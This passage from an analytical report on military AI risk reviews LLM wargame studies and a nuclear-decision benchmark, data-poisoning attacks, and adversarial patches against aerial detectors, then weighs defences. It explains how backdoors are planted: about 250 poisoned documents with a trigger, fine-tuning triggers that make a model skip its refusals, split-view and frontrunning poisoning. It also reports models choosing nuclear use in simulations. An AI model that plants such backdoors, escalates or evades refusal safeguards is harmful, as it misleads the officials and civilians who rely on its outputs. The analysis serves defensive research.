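Deadlines sharply changed the results for one model, GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, it rarely used tactical nuclear weapons (17%) and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained under one time limit may be dangerous under another, so testers should vary the time limit. An attacker could run the same test to learn which time limits make a model dangerous.

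The simulation also included accidents. After a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with a more severe one, and only the side that had acted would know that this was unintended. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times, twice because the program replaced a less extreme action that GPT-5.2 had chosen. In the terms used here, those two wars were accidental escalation combined with a bias towards escalation, and better security would not have prevented them.

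In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which used single multiple-choice questions instead of long games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

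On the escalation questions, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini was the most divided, choosing both no escalation (58%) and nuclear use (1.9%) more often than any other model. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers for three of the eight models.

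These figures look far milder than Payne's partly because they count different things. A game in Payne's tournament averaged about 16 turns with two decisions on each, or roughly 31 opportunities to use a nuclear weapon. If a model chose nuclear use 2% of the time, and every decision were independent, about 47% of such games would include it at least once (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47). The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the models, the scenarios and the rules.

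### What simulations can predict about real use

Payne's rules may have encouraged the behaviour he observed. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. In some scenarios, the aggressor was told that the opportunity might not come again. A model that played to win therefore had good reason to escalate, which may also explain why none of the models ever made a concession. Payne answers a related criticism, that the Cold War setting steered the models, by noting that they behaved very differently from one another in the same setting. This shows that the model matters, but not how severely any of them would act under rules that punished escalation.

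Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. He also cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them, and he expects newer models to replace the ones he tested soon.

Comparing models with people can help show whether the models are unusually aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues did this in 2024, using a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne summarises their result by saying that the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Jensen and colleagues summarise it more cautiously, saying that models can be more aggressive and that their answers shift with the scenario.

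The benchmark avoids some of the problems with Payne's game because it has no score to win and uses real countries. But its multiple-choice format does not imitate real use, as its creators acknowledge. The answers were also unstable. When the same escalation prompt was run five times, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. A model's average tendency may therefore be a poor guide to the single answer that an adviser receives during a crisis. This instability is itself a danger, because an official who asks once will not see that the model might have recommended something else a minute later.

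A lean in a model's choices does not always mean that the model is wrong. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That could be a prejudice from the training data, or it could reflect real differences in North Korea's position. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it cannot be used to determine which explanation is right.

The ship incident shows a larger gap between the simulations and current practice. The simulations test which action a model would recommend, but nobody is reported to have asked the analyst's chatbot for a recommendation. It supplied a false fact, and human officers drew an aggressive conclusion from it. A model that advised restraint in every simulated crisis could still misread a cargo manifest. Such a misreading may be a more likely cause of escalation than an aggressive recommendation, since armed forces already use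 these models to process intelligence and no one in this debate proposes letting them decide on war.

The studies still give a military good reason to test its own models. It could take questions its staff actually ask and repeat each one several times, changing the country, the deadline and the order of the options. Large differences between the answers would show where an unintended bias or an attacker's wording could change the advice.

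### Comparing better security with better checking

A simple calculation shows why the mix of attacks and honest mistakes matters. Suppose that a system produces ten dangerous false outputs a year, two caused by attacks and eight by honest errors. Human checkers miss 10% of them, and people act on whatever the checkers miss. The expected number acted upon is then

(attack-caused outputs + honest false outputs) × share missed = (2 + 8) × 0.10 = 1.0 a year.

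The figures are invented, but the arithmetic shows what each remedy can achieve.

| Measure | Attack-caused | Honest | Share missed | Acted upon each year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 2 | 8 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 75% fewer successful attacks | 0.5 | 8 | 10% | 0.85 |
| No successful attacks at all | 0 | 8 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Half as many misses | 2 | 8 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 75% fewer successful attacks and half as many misses | 0.5 | 8 | 5% | 0.43 |

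Halving the misses achieves more than perfect security would, because it also applies to the eight honest errors. Cutting successful attacks by 75% is better only if attacks cause more than two-thirds of the false outputs that people act on. With eight honest errors a year and the same miss rate for both causes, there would have to be more than 16 successful attacks a year.

Wider use of AI further strengthens the case for prioritising checks on its outputs. GenAI.mil's users entered tens of millions of prompts in its first five months. If one prompt in a million led to a dangerous false output, there would already have been tens of them without any attacker. The number of attacks depends on what enemies want and can do, so it need not grow with the number of prompts.

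The calculation may overstate the benefit of security, because attackers can respond to a lower success rate by trying more often. Four times as many attempts would cancel out a 75% cut. It may also understate the benefit, because it assumes that checkers are equally good at spotting both causes, and an attacker who plants supporting evidence will get more false outputs past them. If checkers missed 40% of false outputs caused by attacks and 10% of those caused by error or bias, attacks would cause a fifth of all false outputs but half of the 1.6 acted upon each year. Halving both miss rates would reduce that figure to 0.8, while cutting attack-caused outputs by 75% would reduce it to 1.0. Better checking would still do more, but by a much smaller margin than if the miss rates were equal.

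### When attackers wait for a crisis

The calculation so far leaves out timing, but an attacker can wait for a crisis. Suppose that crises take up 5% of the year, about 18 days, and that the eight honest errors are spread evenly. On average, 0.4 of them fall in a crisis and 7.6 outside. Suppose also that the attackers save both of their attacks for a crisis, when checkers have less time and miss 30% instead of 10%.

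| Measure | Acted upon in a crisis | Acted upon at other times | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | (2 + 0.4) × 0.30 = 0.72 | 7.6 × 0.10 = 0.76 | 1.48 |
| 75% fewer successful attacks | (0.5 + 0.4) × 0.30 = 0.27 | 7.6 × 0.10 = 0.76 | 1.03 |
| Half as many misses | (2 + 0.4) × 0.15 = 0.36 | 7.6 × 0.05 = 0.38 | 0.74 |

Better checking still gives the lowest total, but better security now gives the lowest number in a crisis because attacks cause five-sixths of the false outputs that arrive then. The higher miss rate does not explain this result, since it raises the crisis figures for all three options in the same proportion.

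The weight given to each column should depend on how much more dangerous a mistake is when two states already expect war. If an act based on a false output is ten times as likely to start a conflict in a crisis as at other times, each such act in the first column should count as ten. The weighted totals are then 7.96 with no change, 3.46 with better security and 3.98 with better checking. In this example, security becomes the better choice once a mistake is a little more than four times as dangerous in a crisis as at other times.

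This result depends on how many of the honest errors fall within the crisis. The share could be higher than assumed, because analysts ask more questions in a crisis and ask them about unfamiliar events. The ship report itself appeared during a war. If 1.2 of the eight honest errors fell within the crisis instead of 0.4, better checking would again do slightly better than better security, even within the crisis, leaving 0.48 false outputs acted upon compared with 0.51.

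Security also has a practical advantage that the numbers don't include. Engineers can do most of the hardening before a crisis, whereas extra checking takes time when commanders have least of it. Halving the misses may therefore be possible in an ordinary month but not during a crisis. This favours spending on security for early-warning and alert systems, which matter most in a crisis, and on extra checks for the much larger number of tools that analysts use every day.

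A force can estimate its own miss rates by inserting known false reports into exercises, including some run at crisis speed. It can estimate unintentional errors by comparing past outputs with what turned out to be true. The number of attacks is much harder to estimate because an enemy may save them for a crisis, leaving defenders none to count in peacetime.

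## Protecting training data, model files and suppliers

A military can do much of the work of protecting an AI model before a crisis begins, by controlling what goes into the model and who handles it. Take a language model that summarises intelligence reports. A company collects text from the web, trains a base model on it (pretraining), and then trains the model further to follow instructions. A contractor adapts it with military examples (fine-tuning). Someone copies the finished file onto a classified network and later replaces it with newer versions. An attacker could interfere at any of these steps, and a control that protects one step may not protect the others.

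Writers on military law already discuss such interference as a weapon. Articles of War's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* argues that the United States may covertly make its adversaries' AI less reliable and must expect them to try the same. In one of its examples, a surveillance classifier trained on contaminated terrain data misreads the battlefield.

### Checking where data comes from

Many public image datasets contain web addresses and captions instead of pictures. A developer downloads the pictures later, sometimes years after the curators made the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and an attacker who buys one can put a different picture at the old address. Researchers call this split-view poisoning because the curator and the developer see different content. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, British, Australian and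 New Zealand agencies, estimates that an attacker can often buy enough control of a dataset to poison it for about $1,000, and sometimes for as little as $60.

Frontrunning poisoning relies on knowing when a website's contents will be copied. Wikipedia, for example, publishes a copy of its contents twice a month, at known times. An attacker who edits a page just before the copy is made gets false text into it, even if volunteers correct the page soon afterwards. The NSA guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. According to IEEE Spectrum, the researchers who demonstrated both attacks had found no evidence at the time that anyone had used them.

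Cryptographic hashes stop split-view poisoning. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single pixel produces a different code. If the curator publishes a hash for each picture, the developer can discard every download that no longer matches. But a hash cannot reveal that a picture was already false when the curator listed it. Hashes also do not help with text crawled from the web, because pages change for legitimate reasons and nobody holds an original to compare them with. The guidance suggests that sites like Wikipedia counter frontrunning by copying their pages in random order or holding back edits until someone has reviewed them. Reviewers may still miss an edit that looks valid to a person but affects a model trained on it.

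The guidance also recommends recording each item's origin and every later change in a ledger that allows additions but no deletions, with each change signed by whoever made it. These records are most useful after something has gone wrong, such as when a source turns out to be hostile and developers need to find everything that came from it and every model trained on it. The records do not show whether the content is true, since a photograph of a rival's port may have a correctly recorded origin and still show dummy ships.

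Origin labels must also stay attached to data as it moves between systems. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes how, on 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario went out beyond the headquarters of the North American air defence command, and American aircraft took off in response. Checks exposed the mistake in less than six minutes. The commentary describes a modern equivalent in which one AI assistant summarises an exercise report, a second turns the summary into a briefing and a third retrieves the briefing. If the exercise label is lost along the way, an officer sees three consistent documents about an event that never happened. It recommends deliberately introducing such faults in tests before deployment.

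### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a certain percentage of its training data, such as 0.1%. For a model that learns from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would mean 260 million poisoned tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a small, fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers collaborated on the study.

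The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The models usually received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

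Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To test for it, they gave each model 300 clean passages with and without the trigger and measured perplexity, which is high when the words in a text are improbable. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

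Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of all four sizes, but the attack failed with only 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A second experiment used poisoned examples to make a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

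Both behaviours were harmless, and operators would notice gibberish at once. A backdoor that could lead to escalation would have to produce a believable falsehood, such as a claim that a certain ship carries missiles. Anthropic points out that earlier researchers found that more complex behaviours, such as bypassing a model's safety training, were harder to plant than gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a base model into a usable assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. One study suggested that gibberish backdoors do survive, but it used models of no more than 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors persist better in larger models, but it did not plant them during pretraining.

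Some press accounts go well beyond these results. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, wrote that attackers need only post 250 poisoned documents online to create a backdoor in "an LLM of any size". The experiment stopped at 13 billion parameters, and many openly released models are far larger. Anthropic writes that nobody yet knows whether the pattern continues in larger models. However, the exaggeration began with people involved in the study. The headline of Anthropic's post, quoted in Birchtree's *LLMs can be poisoned*, refers to "LLMs of any size", and Davies and Gal (2025), two of the study's co-authors, wrote in a summary that the attack works "regardless of model size".

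ExecutiveGov's sentence is also wrong about posting documents online. The researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get a developer to collect and keep them. Anthropic considers this the attacker's main obstacle, more than the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee that a developer would include one web page could make that page longer.

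The result undermines a suggestion in the NSA guidance, published five months earlier, to add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples. In the experiment, 20 times as much clean data gave no protection. Training on clean data *after* the poisoning worked somewhat better. It slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned samples.

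### Filtering out poisoned documents

Developers filter training data by removing items that look statistically unusual or match known signs of tampering. This catches crudely poisoned data, such as pages of random words, more reliably than poisoned documents that read normally. The NSA guidance describes filtering web-scale data as a best-effort exercise and does not prescribe a method.

Suppose a collection of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents but also flags 1% of the clean ones. It flags 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, so only about 1 flagged document in 4,400 is poisoned. Reading a million documents to find 225 is impractical, so the developer discards every flagged document and loses 1% of the clean data. Twenty-five poisoned documents get through, fewer than the number that failed in the experiment.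 To get 250 past the same filter, the attacker would have to plant about 2,500. This assumes that the filter catches or misses each document independently, but documents written to one pattern might all get through.

A force's own datasets are much easier to clean. If the same filter flags 1% of 20,000 clean ship photographs, an analyst can check all 200 false alarms.

Developers can also accept a claim or captioned picture only if it appears on many websites, so an attacker has to corrupt many of them. In intelligence work, this rule could exclude the most valuable report, which may come from a single source. Some poisoned data may also have no visible connection to the behaviour it causes. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Bouaziz and others taught a model to give chosen answers to certain prompts, although neither the prompts nor the answers appeared anywhere in its training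 data. A developer who searched that data for the trigger could therefore miss the attack.

### Guarding the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning matters more to armed forces than pretraining, because they or their contractors usually carry it out. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's openly released model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and it performed about as well as a clean model on standard tests. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

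They also cite an older attack in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. An attacker who did this with the name of a country or a shipping company could bias every later assessment that mentioned it, without causing any dramatic behaviour that someone might notice.

People write or label most fine-tuning data, so the controls largely apply to them. A force can vet them, divide each sensitive subject among several of them, and have a second person recheck a random sample of their work. The attacker needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, which helps the defender because each one is another chance of discovery. Suppose that a set contains 100 poisoned examples and a reviewer rechecks a random 10% of it. If the reviewer recognises every poisoned example they see, the chance of missing all 100 is about 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 1 in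 38,000. If the reviewer recognises only one in five, each has a 2% chance of discovery, and the chance of missing them all rises to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Rechecking therefore depends on the reviewer's knowledge of the subject, and it fails if the reviewer works for the attacker.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

Ordinary testing rarely exposes a backdoor, because the testers do not know the trigger. Even a close guess would not have revealed the backdoor in the study's poisoned models, which behaved normally when the researchers tried phrases resembling the trigger. Guessing the exact trigger is impractical for all but the shortest triggers. If a model's vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, there are 8 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers (200,000³).

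Researchers have therefore looked for signs of a backdoor inside the model. One method from 2019 stimulates individual neurons, the small computing units of a network, to find any that push the output towards one answer whatever the input. Another, fine-pruning, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data, because the backdoor may depend on them, and then briefly retrains the model. Both were designed for networks much simpler than today's language models. A scan that finds nothing rules out only the kinds of backdoor it can detect.

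Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the poison first and the defender can then examine both the data and the model. When a military buys a commercial system, the supplier holds the data and so has this advantage.

### Protecting the model file

Training produces a file of weights, the numerical values that determine how the model responds. The developer can sign this file digitally, and the buyer can check the signature to confirm that nobody has changed or replaced the file since. A force should repeat the check whenever it installs the file or starts the system. The check cannot detect poisoning that happened during training, or a malicious file signed by an attacker who stole the signing key. Some model file formats can contain program code that runs when someone opens the file. Buyers should insist on a format that stores only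 numbers, and first open any new file on an isolated machine.

Permission to read a model's weights should be separate from permission to change them. Read access is enough to steal a copy, and write access allows someone to insert a backdoor without poisoning any data. Very few people should be able to change the weights, and each change should require a second person's approval. These restrictions do not prevent someone from copying the model by querying it repeatedly.

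The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI has no fundamentally new vulnerabilities, but that exploiting them has graver consequences. This is largely right for model files, where familiar computer security tools such as signatures, access limits and logs apply. It is less convincing for training data, which an attacker may be able to corrupt by publishing a web page, without breaking into any system.

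### Buying a model without seeing its data

A former senior US official told CNN that the intelligence agencies' internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine*. If so, private companies have already made most of the important decisions about the training data, and they seldom let customers inspect it. Some of the NSA guidance still applies to military buyers who can't inspect the data.

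| Step in the guidance | Can the buyer use it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer for assurances about its data and sources | Yes | The buyer cannot check the answer |
| Require a formal certificate | Yes | It covers only data that the supplier *knows* to be compromised |
| Ask for evidence that the developer's filters work | Yes | Test results may not apply to new kinds of poison |
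| Check hashes and signatures | Yes, for the model file and the buyer's own data | They reveal nothing about earlier steps |
| Compare the answers of several different models | Yes, for important judgments | The models may have learned from the same poisoned pages |
| Monitor inputs and outputs | Yes | A backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger |
| Filter the original data or add clean data to it | No | Only the developer can do it |

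The certificate gives less assurance than it seems to, because a supplier that never checked its data for poisoning can truthfully declare that it knows of none. Evidence about the supplier's filtering is more useful, particularly if the supplier has hidden harmless test documents in its own data and counted how many its filters caught. The buyer should also ask which earlier models the product builds on because, according to the guidance, a compromised base model can compromise everything derived from it.

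Checks on a supplier's ownership, staff and subcontractors can exclude a company under hostile control, but they do not help when an attacker has broken into a loyal one. A military could instead choose a model whose developers publish the training data and code, and have its own staff inspect both. Such models are often less capable than the leading commercial ones, and an attacker can study them just as closely.

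### Checking every update

An update can undo all of this work, because the new version may come from different data and different people. A force that runs the model on its own computers can refuse any file without a valid signature, repeat its acceptance tests, and compare the old and new versions on the same inputs before switching. It should keep the old version in case it has to revert. These precautions stop a faulty or crudely altered update from reaching every unit at once, but they may miss a dormant backdoor, and they delay genuine fixes. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the force may not know when the model has changed unless the supplier agrees to keep the version fixed.

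Some systems also learn from their users' corrections, which makes every user a supplier of training data. The NSA guidance calls for retesting a model whenever it incorporates new data or user feedback, and for protecting that data as securely as the original training set.

The guidance's rule of thumb is that gradual changes in a model's performance suggest drift, meaning that real-world data has moved away from the training data, while abrupt changes suggest an attack. The rule is a poor basis for accusing anyone, because a patient attacker could make changes slowly and a backdoor has no effect on performance until it is first used. Drift can also be abrupt. One cause the guidance lists is a switch from miles to kilometres in the incoming data, which would change performance suddenly. In a crisis, a force that followed the rule could mistake an engineering error of this kind for an enemy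 attack.

### Mixing secret and open data

Protecting the model does not protect the information it analyses after delivery. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) explains that militaries have reason to combine their own sensor readings and secret intelligence with commercial and public sources, because decision-support systems generally work better with more data. But each added source gives an attacker another way to introduce false information, and AI has made forged documents and synthetic images cheap to produce. The paper's example is the false report about the Chinese ship. That report is evidence that mixed data can mislead analysts, but not that anyone has exploited the mixing of sources.

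There is better evidence of attempts to influence what chatbots repeat. ExecutiveGov describes research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that made a coordinated attempt to get AI models to reproduce propaganda. Follow-up research found that popular chatbots cited websites connected to the network.

Keeping data separate can also lead to deaths. A US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Business Today, citing Bloomberg, reports that years earlier an analyst had recorded that the building, a former naval facility, was now a school, but had done so in a software tool that nobody had linked to the main target database. The missing information was the military's own, but the same argument applies to public maps and local news, which may be the first sources to show that a building's use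 has changed.

A force can keep much of the benefit of mixing open and protected data by limiting how it uses the open data. It could use open data alone to question a target or stop a strike, but require confirmation from a protected source before using it to raise an alert or add a target. An attacker could still plant evidence that a missile depot is a hospital, and the force might then spare a legitimate target. That would be a military loss, but it is much less likely to widen a war than a strike on a false target.

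Data that mixes secret and open material is harder to check because fewer people may see it. The NSA guidance recommends classifying an AI system's output at the same level as its input. If a summary includes secret intelligence, an outside specialist who could have spotted a forged shipping document may not be allowed to read it. An analyst can reduce this problem by having the system assess the open material first, so that more people can examine that part before anyone adds the secret intelligence.

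### Damage beyond the intended target

Bresnick and Probasco argue that a state that poisons an opponent's data may intend only to fool a targeting system, but that the corrupted data can also cause economic losses, civilian harm and possibly escalation. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, published their article on 19 November 2026, and Homeland Security News Wire reposted its opening as *The Data Is the Target*.

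Suppose a navy feeds false positions into a commercial ship-tracking service to confuse an enemy's targeting software. A neutral state's coastguard uses the same service and sees a false report of a warship close to its shore. The neutral state might send ships to investigate or put its forces on alert. This would be inadvertent escalation, because the navy never meant to involve the neutral state.

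Poisoned training data is even harder to contain, because the attacker cannot know who will collect it and cannot withdraw it afterwards. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Hershkovitz (2026) compares AI to a three-storey building, with data at the bottom, the algorithms that learn from it in the middle, and the applications that people use at the top. According to the INSS summary, an attack on the data may later lead an application to produce a distorted assessment or recommendation. A state could plant false documents during one dispute and find them affecting an ally's intelligence system during another.

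This argument is still hypothetical, and researchers have done little to test it. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, observes that research on AI and strategic stability has mostly dealt with systems that work and has paid little attention to attacks that disrupt them. Even without better evidence, a defender can list the commercial and public data services its military systems depend on. It can also arrange for each provider to warn it quickly of any corruption, and decide in advance which systems will stop using the data until someone has checked it.

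## Making image and sensor models harder to deceive

A pattern on a vehicle's roof can make a recognition model miss the vehicle, even if the model's training data is clean, its supplier is trustworthy and nobody has altered its file. Using such a pattern is an evasion attack, since it changes only what the camera records. A defender can make the model more accurate on altered scenes, or check its output against sensors that the alteration does not affect.

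### Why a small change can mislead a model

An image classifier turns the values in a picture into a score for each possible answer, and the highest score wins. Take a simplified one that multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for "missile launcher". A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, because every pixel has one each for red, green and blue. Suppose that the values run from 0 to 1 and that every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who knows the weights raises each value that has a positive weight by 2/255 and lowers all the others by the same amount. A person would be unlikely to notice, but every change pushes the score in the same direction, so it rises by

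150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18.

If each value rose or fell at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.003. Real networks are far more complicated, but over small changes they behave enough like this one for the attack to work.

This also explains why a vulnerable model can do well in ordinary tests. Testers usually measure average accuracy on images similar to the training data, perhaps with some random noise or bad weather added. An attacker instead searches for the rare images that cause a particular error, and a score of 99% on the test set is little help in predicting how long that search would take.

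On a battlefield, an attacker usually can't adjust every pixel but can change some of them a lot. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that does this. To design one, the attacker pastes a draft into many pictures at different angles and brightnesses, measures how confident the model is that it sees a vehicle, and adjusts the pattern to lower that confidence, often over thousands of rounds. Matt Turek, an official at the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), warned that such a patch could make a model overlook an object or classify a tank as a school bus, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*.

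### Hidden vehicles and false launchers

Attacks on object detectors can make them miss real targets or report false ones. *DisPatch* (2025), which presents a defence against both, calls these "hiding" and "creating" attacks. A hiding attack might use a patch to stop a drone's detector from finding a missile launcher, or a tank, as in Turek's example. A creating attack might use a pattern that makes the detector report a civilian lorry as a launcher, which could lead commanders who believe the report to strike first.

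Concealment can also contribute to escalation. A state that discovers hidden launchers may conclude that its rival was preparing a surprise attack. If a patch hides civilian vehicles parked beside a legitimate target, commanders may approve a strike they would otherwise have refused. But a false report of a launcher is more directly dangerous because it gives commanders a reason to attack. Testers should therefore measure missed objects and false detections separately, because a single accuracy figure would combine them. Many experiments, including the two aerial studies below, test only whether objects can be hidden.

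### What happens when researchers print the patches

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked YOLOv3, an older detector, with full knowledge of how it worked. They designed one patch for a car's roof, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, and a set of strips to lie on the ground around the car. When they first tested the patterns in digital images, the roof patch cut the detector's mean average precision, a measure that combines how many vehicles it finds with how many of its detections are correct, from 56% to 6%. A random pattern in the same place cut it to 20%, which is 36 of the 50 points lost, although Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the designed pattern.

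They then printed the patches and filmed real cars from about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres. On a side street, the roof patch reduced the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its usual level. In one of the drone tests over a car park, it reduced confidence only to 75%. The strips had reduced confidence most in the digital images, but on the street they did worse than the roof patch, reducing it to 43% in one test and 75% in another. These figures compare a patched car with a bare one, so some of the loss may come from covering the roof. The detector can also still report a car at lower confidence, depending on the threshold the operator has set.

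A second study found much weaker effects. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, restricted their designs to colours that a particular printer could produce, to the size of a flat panel on a vehicle, and to detail that a camera could capture from altitude. A decal two metres across was about 36 pixels wide in their images. They compared each design with a control decal of the same size. In simulation, the designed decals raised the failure rate of any of the four object detectors they tested by at most 2.6 percentage points over the control.

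Results varied widely across segmentation models, which label every pixel. Before adjustment for the control, decals in the printer's colours succeeded 78% of the time against one model and less than 2% of the time against another. The researchers also tested printed decals and detected no effect. This does not contradict the simulation, which had predicted a 12.1% success rate, because the physical test could rule out only rates above 13.3%.

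In another of their simulations, they tailored a separate printable decal to each of 24 images, and every attack succeeded. A single decal designed for all vehicles succeeded on 42% of the same images. This helps explain why printed patches often work less well than expected, since a real decal has to work from whatever height and angle the drone approaches. An attacker who knew when a satellite would pass over a fixed site could design for fewer views, so a parked vehicle may be easier to disguise than a moving one.

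Some "physical" tests are even further from military conditions. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used model cars at 1:24 scale. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) placed a 180-millimetre printed car in front of projected photographs, and had too few test images to calculate a reliable score. These experiments show that a pattern can still work after being printed and photographed, but they don't measure how often it would fool a drone in flight.

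### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it is still learning. The developer solves

min(θ) E(x, y) [ max(δ ∈ S) L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

Here x is a training image and y its correct label. The model f has adjustable weights θ, and δ is a change to the image chosen from S, the set of changes the developer allows the simulated attacker to make. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the training data. The developer looks for the weights that give the smallest average loss when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image.

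In practice, training alternates between attack and repair.

1. Take a labelled image, such as a lorry seen from above.
2. Search for the allowed change that raises the loss most, usually by making a series of small adjustments and cancelling any part that goes outside S.
3. Adjust the weights so that the model labels the altered image correctly.
4. Repeat with the rest of the data, attacking the updated model each time.

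If the search takes ten adjustments per image, training needs roughly eleven rounds of calculation where ordinary training needs one.

The protection depends heavily on S. Training a model only on invisible pixel changes gives it no examples of attacks such as a bright sheet on a roof. For a drone's detector, S should include patches of realistic sizes and positions, at the angles and heights from which the drone will see them. It should also include patterns that make lorries look like launchers, or the training may reduce only the concealing error. Even then, the model may perform worse against other attacks, as Puscas warned.

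Adversarial training also does not prove that a model is robust. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes it as the most successful defence of its kind at the time, but notes that testing can show only that a particular attack found no error. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed effective.

A developer can also try to clean the image before the detector sees it. *DisPatch* uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw the picture, then detects and corrects the manipulated parts. Its developers report that it outperforms earlier defences and withstands attackers who adapt to it. But *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) warns that defences are vulnerable to patches and noise their designers didn't plan for, and that a shortage of patch datasets holds back the development of better defences. *A Single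 Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of patterned clothing defeated several defences in the physical world. A buyer should therefore ask for results against attackers who knew how the defence worked and designed their patches to beat it.

### Guaranteed bounds from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can prove that changes to an image below a certain size will not alter the system's answer. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Small, carefully chosen changes have little effect because the random noise is much larger.

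Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for any change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

- R is the guaranteed radius. To compare a change with it, square the change to each value in the image, add up the squares and take the square root.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on the scale where values run from 0 to 1.
- pA is the probability that the underlying classifier gives the most common answer to a noisy copy. A lower bound on this probability will also do.
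- pB is the probability of the second most common answer, or an upper bound on it.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre.

Suppose that σ = 0.5, and that the classifier answers "lorry" for 90% of the noisy copies and "launcher" for 10%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, so

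R = (0.5/2)(1.28 + 1.28) = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

An attacker could change one value by up to 163 of its 255 brightness levels, 100 values by up to 16 levels each, or 1,000 values by up to 5 levels each without altering the answer. The guarantee holds however the attacker chooses the change. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody could guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

In practice, the system has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. More copies reduce that chance but take more computing time, which a small drone may not have.

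### Why the bound says little about camouflage, decoys or false signals

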